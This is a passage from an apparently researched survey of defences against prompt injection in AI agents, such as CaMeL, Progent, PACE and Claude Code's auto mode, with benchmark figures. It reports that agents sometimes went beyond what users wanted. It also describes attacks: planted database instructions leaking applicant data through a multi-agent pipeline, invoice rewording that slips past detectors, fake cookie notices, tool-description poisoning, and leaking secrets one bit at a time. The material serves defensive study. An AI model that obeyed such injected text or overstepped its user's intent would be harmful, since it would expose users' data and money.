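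A program that lacks a token can't act, even if no one wrote a rule to stop it, but a CaMeL tool can act with all of the user's authority if its policy is missing or too permissive. CaMeL's trusted computing base includes every policy, every label on incoming data, and the code that carries labels from one value to the next.

Labels can also prevent leaks that tokens alone can't. A program with one token for reading a secret file and another for writing to a public file can copy the secret into the public file, since it is allowed to do both. In CaMeL, the list of permitted readers stays attached to the data, so a policy can block the write.

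*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) treats a capability as a value labeled as having a trusted origin, which a sink must receive before it acts. On that view, a system that tracks labels can imitate capability tokens, provided it never loses a label.

### Where the labels get lost

CaMeL's records exist only inside its interpreter, which becomes a problem when one agent gives work to another. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with three agents, each protected by CaMeL. A coordinator took the user's requests, a second agent queried a database, and a third sent messages. The user asked for a Slack message to Julie summarizing all the job applicants. An attacker had planted instructions in the database to send the applicants' details to an outside email address.

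The first two agents handled the attacker's text as data, and it did not change their programs. Then the coordinator pasted the summary into an instruction for the third agent. The instruction began roughly "Send this summary to Julie via Slack", and the third agent treated the entire message as its user's request. Its privileged model read the attacker's words and added a step to its program that emailed the applicants' details to the attacker.

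The researchers, who include one of CaMeL's designers, had switched off CaMeL's policies for this test. Turning them on in each agent might not have helped, because the third agent treats whatever its user sends as trusted. Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and outside data through separate channels and keeps the records with the data. On their multi-agent extension of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time with no defence, 0.2% with a separate CaMeL in each agent, and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The flaw is real but rarely mattered against the benchmark's attacks, which weren't designed to exploit it. Multi-CaMeL completes fewer tasks, though the loss is modest with the strongest models.

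*AgentCap* (2026), published in November, uses signed tokens that are much closer to Hardy's capabilities. The tokens can travel between agents because any program can check the signature. Each one belongs to a single agent and session, and limits the action, resource, lifetime and budget. An agent can pass on part of its authority to another agent but can't add to it. A gateway checks the token before forwarding a tool call. With GPT-5.4, no attack succeeded on the AgentDojo or InjecAgent benchmarks. However, a written policy still determines which tokens an agent can get.

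*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) moves the check to before the program runs, as Google did with SQL. An untrusted model in the cloud writes programs in a language whose compiler tracks capabilities. Secrets have the type `Classified[String]`, and the type checker rejects any program that would send them anywhere except to a trusted model on the user's own machine, even one written to evade the rule. Agents could still summarise classified incident reports and remove names from employee reviews. According to Garby and colleagues, the system resisted all but one of 1,926 attacks on AgentDojo.

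### Measured costs and remaining leaks

The first version of the CaMeL paper reported that CaMeL solved 67% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a figure that Tallam and Miller's *Operationalizing CaMeL* repeated in July 2025. A revised version of the CaMeL paper reported 77%, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. The usual figures for CaMeL's token use come from an older model, GPT-4o. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that, on the median task, CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent.

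Strict policies cause far more tasks to fail than separating the two models does. When Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks with GPT-5.2, it completed 67% with its policies off and 37.5% with them on. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival design, reports that CaMeL's released code completed only 29 of 97 tasks across the whole benchmark, and that none of 629 attempted attacks succeeded.

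The policies are also needed against only some of the attacks counted in the totals. The banking suite pairs each of 16 tasks with nine attacks. In 97 of those 144 pairs, the attack needs a step that would never appear in the program for the user's task, such as a payment when the user asked for a summary. Writing the program first is normally enough to stop those attacks. Policies matter for the other 47, where the program already contains a step that the attacker could misuse.

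CaMeL's designers also identified side channels that can leak secrets. Tallam and Miller illustrate one with a program that fetches a web page a secret number of times, so the page's owner can learn the number by counting visits. An error that occurs only when a secret meets some condition reveals one bit, and a program's running time can reveal more.

Garby and colleagues found further leaks in CaMeL's interpreter. It misses some implicit flows because it raises a variable's label only on the branch the program takes. It also treated an untrusted value as trusted once that value was inside a longer string. The part of CaMeL that retries a failed program runs outside the interpreter and tracks no labels. A policy's refusal can depend on a secret, so repeated attempts can reveal the whole secret one bit at a time.

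Most of these leaks would be hard to use. The privileged model never reads attackers' text, so attackers need the user's own request to produce a program with the right structure. But the leaks show that CaMeL lacks the kind of guarantee its design seems to offer. Garby and colleagues built an alternative whose interpreter comes with a computer-checked proof that secrets can't influence public results, apart from what an observer could learn when a program fails to finish. CaMeL's designers called this kind of formal treatment a "crucial direction" for later work.

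### Progent's rules for each tool call

Progent (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) leaves the agent unchanged and checks each tool call before it runs, using a policy made of rules about the tool's name and arguments. For example, a rule might permit Slack messages only if the recipient is `alice`. Rules that forbid a call take priority over rules that permit one, and Progent blocks any call that no rule covers.

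A language model writes the first policy from the user's request and can propose changes as the agent learns more. An ordinary program then compares the old policy *P* with the proposed policy *P*′. If *A*(*P*) is the set of tool calls that *P* permits, the change is safe to apply automatically when

*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*).

The program uses an SMT solver, which works out whether any values can satisfy a set of logical conditions. The solver searches for a call that *P*′ permits and *P* doesn't. If such a call exists, the change needs approval. The agent's powers therefore can't grow between approvals, whatever an attacker does to the model that writes the policies.

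Suppose a user asks the agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice. The first policy permits only a search for that email. The email asks for a summary of recent emails to be posted to the user's Slack, so the model proposes adding permission to read email and post to Slack. This expands the policy, and the user approves it. When the agent finds the user's Slack name, Progent automatically narrows the policy to allow posts only to that name. One of the recent emails contains an instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. If this leads the model to propose permission to send email, the solver detects another expansion and the user can refuse it.

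With GPT-4o as both the agent and the policy writer, Progent cut the success rate of AgentDojo's attacks from 39.9% to 1.0%, and the agent completed about as many tasks as it did undefended. On another benchmark, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Shi and colleagues approved every expansion automatically in these tests, to imitate a careless user. The 1.0% therefore mainly reflects how well the model wrote policies against attacks that nobody had designed to fool it. It doesn't measure the guarantee about shrinking powers, because that depends on somebody refusing bad expansions. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, no attacks succeeded. Only 6% of the changes were expansions, so the reviewer had fairly little to do.

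Progent checks which calls an agent makes but doesn't track where their arguments came from. If the policy permits any text in a Slack message to `alice`, an attacker can use an injection to choose that text. Shi and colleagues exclude attacks on the agent's written answers and attacks that stay within the permissions a task needs, such as tricking a shopping agent into preferring the attacker's product.

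### PACE combines permissions with origins

*PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) adds a check on where the data came from. It first argues against relying on review before installation. For example, an add-on that sends email may include written instructions that tell the model how to compose each message. A harmless version uses a fixed template, while a malicious one tells the model to include a password. Both versions have the same code, so a reviewer who relies on the code can't tell them apart, and the system must still check each email as the agent sends it.

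PACE makes two checks just before each tool call. The first compares the call's effects with capabilities that a program derives from the user's request. These capabilities limit the call's purpose, resources, arguments and budget, and they have an expiry date. Text written by a model can't create or widen them. The second check uses a graph of how data has moved through the session. If a path leads from untrusted or secret data to a harmful effect, PACE searches for the least disruptive way to cut it, usually by blocking the call.

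These are the AgentDojo results for three models. The attack columns give the most successful group of attacks on each model, and the last two give the benchmark's score for completed tasks:

| Model | Attacks, undefended | Attacks, PACE | Tasks, undefended | Tasks, PACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.8-27B | 48.0% | 0.0% | 62.6% | 59.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 99.8% | 5.1% | 75.7% | 75.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 100.0% | 8.1% | 73.8% | 72.1% |

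Across eight benchmarks, PACE had the lowest attack success rate in 62 of 79 comparisons and tied for the lowest in another 14. Li and colleagues also searched for new attacks on 30 AgentDojo cases. Their attacks succeeded in 21 cases without a defence and in none with PACE, but with only 30 cases, the true success rate against PACE could be as high as about 11%.

However, the tested version isn't the one with fully proved guarantees. In the certified version, a call that the path check blocks stays blocked, but the tested version can restore it if the permission check approves. Restoring calls made the agent much more useful. In a separate test of the components, the path check alone lowered the AgentDojo task score from 76.8% to 13.6%, while the permission check alone lowered it only to 64.6% and stopped the same attacks. On another benchmark, the path check proposed cuts for 5,842 of 6,647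 calls, so the certified version would probably refuse most of what an agent tries to do.

The path check may still help against attacks that misuse permitted calls, but Li and colleagues found no security benefit unique to the full combination. For now, the evidence for PACE mostly supports checking each call against permissions derived from the user's request, which is close to what Progent does.

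### Who writes the policies?

All these designs need someone to decide what the agent may do. CaMeL's designers acknowledge that users must write and maintain security policies. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, is nervous about any design that requires this of users, and admits he still hasn't fully figured out the permission system of Amazon's cloud. Tallam and Miller expect CaMeL's separate policy functions to become inconsistent and hard to audit in a company with hundreds of tools.

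Google's SQL rule banned outside text from queries in every program, so it was much easier to write than a policy for an agent, which depends on the task. For example, sending an email is necessary when the user asks for one but suspicious when the user wants a summary. A policy loose enough for every task stops few attacks, so Progent writes a new one for each request.

Having a model write the rules saves work but makes the guarantee depend on the model's judgement. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that Progent's updates could loosen its rules when a tool returns an attacker's text, and that people also make mistakes when they write the rules by hand. In *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source* (Zheng, Zhang and Mao, 2026), a model writes short-lived permissions, and an ordinary program checks them before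 any action takes effect. The program can reject a permission that goes beyond its sources, but those sources still have to describe what the user wanted.

Tools can at least find some errors before they do harm. AgentCap's analyser looks for combinations of rules that permit too much or too little. CaMeLoT checks CaMeL's program before it runs. For example, a security team might require approval before an agent disconnects a computer from the network. CaMeL would detect a missing approval only on reaching that step, perhaps after a long investigation. CaMeLoT detects it before the program starts and gives the privileged model an example of how the program would break the rule, so the model can write a better program. CaMeLoT can also enforce rules about a whole task, such as requiring the agent to close every ticket it opens.

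### When the file contains the instructions

Like FIDES, CaMeL has trouble with the AgentDojo tasks that tell an agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. In Garby and colleagues' tests with the policies switched off, CaMeL's privileged model found a way to do one of these tasks by writing a program that read each instruction and called whichever tool it named. An attacker who controlled the file could make it call any tool the program could call, even though the program still followed its plan.

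Garby and colleagues' own agent handles such tasks with explicit exceptions. When the privileged model writes the program, it can mark particular untrusted values as acceptable for particular uses, and it does so before reading the file, so the file's contents can't influence the exceptions. The agent completed 75% of the banking tasks with GPT-5.2, twice as many as CaMeL with its policies on. Across three models, it resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. In both failures, the user had asked the agent to pay a bill by following the instructions in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. Without exceptions, the agent blocks this attack but can't pay the genuine bill.

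An attacker can also exploit choices that the plan leaves open. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) applies the design to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. Such a plan may include a step for dismissing cookie notices, so the researchers disguised an advertisement as a cookie notice. The agent followed a legitimate branch of its plan and clicked on the advertisement. Comparing the screenshot with the page's underlying code caught only some of these fakes.

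Progent can handle tasks like the one in Alice's email because it can add permissions to its policy while the agent works. But its solver can show only that a change adds permissions, not whether the request came from Alice's list or from an attacker. The person who approves the change has to work that out.

Users can make that decision easier by leaving the agent less to look up. If a user asks the agent to pay the bill in a file, the file's contents determine both the payee and the amount. If the user instead names the electricity company and sets a limit of $100, the program can take the payee from the user's account records and only the amount from the file. An attacker who rewrites the file could then make the user overpay the electricity company, up to the limit.

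## How well tested are these agent designs, and who uses them?

An attack hidden in a bill also shows how misleading a benchmark score can be. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) gave an agent AgentDojo's task of paying a bill stored in a file, and protected the agent with PIGuard, one of the detectors that Nasr and colleagues had broken. AgentDojo's standard attack adds a message to the bill ordering the agent to send money to the attacker. PIGuard removed the order and the attack failed. An automated attacker then rewrote the bill as an ordinary invoice, with a verification fee of 0.01 and a notice that the payee's account had changed. No sentence in it read as an instruction to the agent, so PIGuard let it through and the agent paid the attacker.

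With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, none of the standard attacks got past PIGuard, but 28% of the rewritten ones did. Benchmarks use a fixed set of attacks, so a defence can score well by recognising features that those attacks happen to share. A good score can also be due to the model rather than the defence. Claude Haiku 4.5 obeyed only 0.3% of the standard attacks with no defence, so almost any defence added to it looks excellent.

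Researchers therefore use adaptive attacks. According to *PIPETTE* (2026), machine-learning researchers usually use the term for attacks by someone who knows the defence, while security researchers use it for attacks refined over repeated tries. A serious attacker would do both, as Nasr and colleagues did when they broke twelve defences. They did not test any of the designs that check actions outside the model.

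### Progent against one hand-written attack

In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent with an attack of the first kind. A small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, served as both the agent and the policy writer. They took the first eight user tasks from each of three AgentDojo suites, paired them with every attack in the suite, and ran the whole test three times. Their own attack described the malicious action as a harmless step that the user had already authorised, in the hope that the policy writer would permit it. These are the average attack success rates:

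| Suite | No defence, standard attack | Progent, standard attack | Progent, hand-written attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Workspace | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Mean | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

The test shows very little about how well Progent works. The workspace results can't be used to judge it, because the attacks failed there even without Progent. The hand-written attack did worse overall than the standard one, probably because its gentler wording was less persuasive to the agent, so the 2.6% may reflect a weak attack more than a strong defence. The three runs gave similar results, but they repeated the same attacks, so they don't show how Progent would perform against different ones. Narisetty and colleagues, whose company builds security tools on this kind of design, note that they did not try a machine-optimised attack or one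 that used only tools Progent already permitted.

In this test, Progent also reduced the share of tasks the agent completed under attack from 45.2% to 27.1%, and each task took about 15 times as many model calls.

### Attacks that improve by trial and error

Ma and colleagues' test was of the second kind. Their attacker is a model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, that writes an injection, learns only how many times it worked, considers why, and tries again. It gets six rounds and doesn't know which defence it faces. The test covered ten defences, five agent models and 389 pairs of task and attack. These are some of the results for GPT-4o-mini, the model that was easiest to fool:

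| Defence | Standard attacks | Improved attacks | Tasks completed, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.6% | 52.4% | 66.7% |
| PIGuard | 0.0% | 28.0% | 43.9% |
| DRIFT | 2.6% | 6.4% | 49.1% |
| Progent | 8.2% | 7.7% | 63.2% |
| CaMeL | 0.0% | 0.0% | 26.3% |

DRIFT plans the tool calls in advance but also relies on a model to spot instructions that conflict with the user's task, which an attacker can try to fool. Across all five models, the improved attacks never succeeded more than 7.7% of the time against Progent or 1.8% against CaMeL. These low rates are better evidence than the Progent test above that rewording an attack helps little against a check outside the model. But the attacker had only six blind rounds and practised against a version of Progent that used a different model to write its policies. An attacker who practised on the real configuration might do better.

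Attacks succeeded more often when the user's request was vague. With DeepSeek-v4-Flash as the agent, 20.8% of attacks (5 of 24) succeeded against Progent when the user asked the agent to follow whatever instructions an outside text contained, compared with 3% to 4% when the user named the action. Those counts are small, but the undefended agents showed the same pattern in larger numbers.

*Only What You've Signed up For* (October 2026) tested a defence that enforces a fixed policy while the model generates its output. The attacker knew the defence and refined the attack. No attack succeeded when the policy was correct. When a model chose the policy, attacks succeeded in about 10% of the banking scenarios and none in the other three suites.

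### Tasks that change along the way

*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) notes that even adaptive attacks usually reuse the tasks of older benchmarks. This makes designs that fix a plan before reading anything look better than they are, because only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan. In *AgentDyn*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) built 60 tasks that all require a change of plan. The tasks involve shopping, GitHub and daily life, and take about seven steps each. Every task also includes an outside instruction that the agent has to follow, such as an instruction on a checkout page to log in first.

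| Defence | GPT-4o, tasks completed | GPT-4o, attacks | Gemini 2.5 Pro, tasks completed | Gemini 2.5 Pro, attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 37.8% | 51.7% | 20.6% |
| PIGuard | 10.0% | 1.7% | 11.7% | 1.8% |
| Progent | 6.7% | 1.7% | 25.0% | 1.6% |
| DRIFT | 30.0% | 0.8% | 36.7% | 1.1% |
| CaMeL | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

CaMeL's program can't include steps that only become necessary after it is written, so CaMeL completed no tasks with any model. Its perfect security score means little, because an agent that completes no tasks gives an attacker little to hijack. Progent can add permissions as it works, but with about 33 tools it often assigned the wrong permissions. These errors accumulated until it was blocking almost every useful tool.

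The test was harsh on these designs because Li and colleagues told the agents to finish every task without asking the user for confirmation, and CaMeL and Progent both rely on the user to approve exceptions. But it was also lenient, because the attacks were fixed and, as the researchers acknowledge, weak against the newest models. Relying on such attacks also weakens their suggestion that training may be the more practical defence. Meta SecAlign, a model trained to ignore injections, completed 55% of the tasks while 9% of attacks succeeded, but adaptive attacks had already beaten that training 96% of the time.

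A design called ROPE did much better. It blocks a call if a sensitive argument, such as a payee, came from untrusted text. When Ma and colleagues ran AgentDyn with GPT-4o-mini, an agent using ROPE completed 43.3% of the tasks, compared with 46.7% for an undefended agent, and their improved attacks succeeded 2.9% of the time. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, ROPE reduced task completion more, from 36.7% to 25.0%. Several of the same researchers designed ROPE, so an independent test would be useful, but the result suggests that at least some checks outside the model can work on AgentDyn.

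### What proofs and experiments leave out

An experiment runs real software but covers only the attacks and tasks that somebody tried. A proof can cover every text an attacker might write, but it applies to a mathematical description of the system, so even a flawless proof doesn't show that the deployed code follows the design. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt add a third kind of evidence, an audit of whether the access rules match what the organisation intended, and argue that none of the three can replace the others.

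For example, Peters-Gill and colleagues show that their design, Multi-CaMeL, keeps outside text from changing which steps the agents take. But their software extends CaMeL's interpreter, so it still misses some of the implicit flows that Garby and colleagues found there.

*Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) measured how much the code matters, using 33 variants of harmful tool calls. Some added an extra recipient to an email, for example, or used a web address that starts with a trusted name but leads elsewhere. A simple list of permitted tools would have let 27 of them through. Naive checks on the arguments let 18 through, careful checks 6, and permissions tied to the user's task 1. Attacks that didn't vary the arguments would not have revealed any difference between the naive and careful checks.

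Proofs and experiments both normally assume that the labels and policies are correct and that the user's request is honest. Policies are hard to get right even for a simple payment. *APEX* (2026) points out that an agent asked to pay Alice may first have to read her account number somewhere.

The third assumption fails when a user copies a prompt from a website, because the design then treats a stranger's words as the user's. Benchmarks rarely reveal this problem because they treat the user's request as genuine.

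### Harm without a forbidden action

Suppose an email makes Alice's summariser falsely report that a supplier has cancelled an order. The agent has called no forbidden tool and leaked nothing, but Alice may now place a second order. CaMeL's designers explicitly exclude such attacks from the threats it is meant to stop, and Narisetty and colleagues expect the problem to grow as people act on more text written by agents.

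Aljumaily and colleagues tested their strictest monitor in a simulation where the model obeys every injected instruction. The attacker still achieved something in 23% of episodes, by putting false statements in a report the agent was allowed to write or a phishing link in an email it was allowed to send. Stricter argument checks wouldn't help, because the policy permits these calls. The average harm was only 0.69 out of 10, but the researchers scored harm only by which tool was called, so writing any file counts as 3, even if the file is a maintenance report that wrongly says a machine is safe.

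### Approval by habit

Most of these designs fall back on asking the user, so their security depends partly on whether users read the question. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. The same users reject 39% of the plans the agent shows them, so they do object when the question seems worth reading.

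Anthropic also commissioned an experiment in which a research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers coding work and, partway through, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They weren't working on their own projects and had less to lose than a real developer, so the refusal rate in ordinary use is probably higher than 13.6%, but this doesn't explain the decline over a session as easily.

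Other evidence suggests the same. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 participants said they chose "Always Allow" just to dismiss prompts, and only three read the prompts carefully. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by agents. Between their earlier and later reviews, approvals rose from 30.1% to 36.8% and requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%, although better code could explain some of this shift.

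Many prompts also give the user little to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and found that inadequate user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt was uninformative. For instance, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but the script could contain anything.

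Approving one exact action at a time, as Alice did with her reply, doesn't have to mean constant interruptions. In *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026), designs of this kind needed an average of 0.75 approval prompts per AgentDojo task and blocked no legitimate work, though the approvers were simulated. Prompts can also offer limited permissions, such as emailing only addresses at one company. In *Options, Not Clicks*, people granted these permissions 3.5 times as often when the interface was designed to suggest them.

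Limiting the number of requests also matters, because an agent can keep asking until the reviewer slips. Aljumaily and colleagues propose refusing every request after a set number. In their simulation, when a human reviewer was the only defence, the reviewer eventually approved something severe in nearly every case.

### A model in place of the user

Anthropic responded by replacing most prompts with a classifier called auto mode. It became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans on 14 August 2026. In late October, Anthropic began extending it to most of its Claude apps. Auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the testers saw, far more than the testers blocked.

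Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the web pages and files the agent has read. This design resembles the Alignment Critic in Chrome's browsing agent. A separate probe scans the pages and files and adds a warning if they look malicious.

But an early version of the classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

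Trajectory Labs made 720 attempts at prompt injection against three Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded, compared with 5.83% against GPT-5.6 Sol in the equivalent mode of OpenAI's Codex. The same attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time against Claude models without auto mode, so the test is weak evidence of what auto mode's classifier added. The attacks had also been tuned against an older Claude model, so the test doesn't show how the classifier would do against attacks tuned against it.

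### How safe designs spread in ordinary software

Google's compilers enforced its safe query strings, so developers didn't have to decide whether to use them. Google says its frameworks also come with safe settings, which developers can change only after an expert's review, and that automated tools rewrite old calls across the whole repository. In other cases, platform owners made the choice for everyone, as Chrome did with Site Isolation and Apple did with memory tagging.

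Governments have mostly relied on persuasion. In March 2024, after the MOVEit attacks, CISA and the FBI issued an alert asking software executives to order formal reviews of their companies' code for SQL injection. Two months later, CISA launched its Secure by Design pledge, which Google signed. The voluntary pledge has seven goals, including reducing whole classes of vulnerability. It can encourage companies to change code they control, but it gives nobody the power to remove an unsafe interface from other people's software.

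Google distinguishes a product that is secure by design from one that is secure by default, meaning that it is safe as installed. By that standard, several of the released protections for agents meet the first description but not the second:

| Protection | On by default in late 2026? | What makes the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's auto mode | Yes, on most individual and team plans | A model |
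| ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode | No | Fixed restrictions |
| FIDES in Microsoft's Agent Framework | No, experimental | Label checks |
| Label checks in GitHub Copilot CLI | No, experimental | Label checks |

No widely used agent product appears to turn on a design like CaMeL, FIDES or Progent by default. The default protections either rely on a model's judgement or ask the user. Companies have not adopted the stricter designs partly because they are new and partly because they block legitimate work. A developer can almost always rewrite a query safely within a few minutes of a compiler error, but when a policy blocks an agent's next step, there may be no other way to do the task.

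Users also turn protections off. Anthropic found that before auto mode became the default, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks bypassed. Users would probably do the same with a stricter design unless it blocked very little.

### Tools written by other people

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) lets an agent connect to tools that anyone can write, much as a website can load scripts from other companies. This removes the central control that Google relied on. The agent's maker can't write a policy for a tool it has never seen or label the tool's data, and the standard doesn't yet include labels, so whoever connects the tool has to do both.

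MCP also gives attackers a new way to reach the model. Each tool comes with a description of what it does, which the model reads before calling any tools. *ToolFence* (2026) describes an attack called tool poisoning, in which an attacker puts instructions in the description of a malicious tool. Designs that plan before reading untrusted data are exposed to this attack because the planning model has to know what the tools do. If it reads the attacker's description while planning, the plan may be compromised before the agent opens any email.

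A company can limit the danger by approving each tool and fixing its description in advance, much as Google reviews unsafe queries. Individual users rarely have anyone to do this for them. They add a tool because they need it, and the prompt asking whether they trust it is one of many they are asked to approve.
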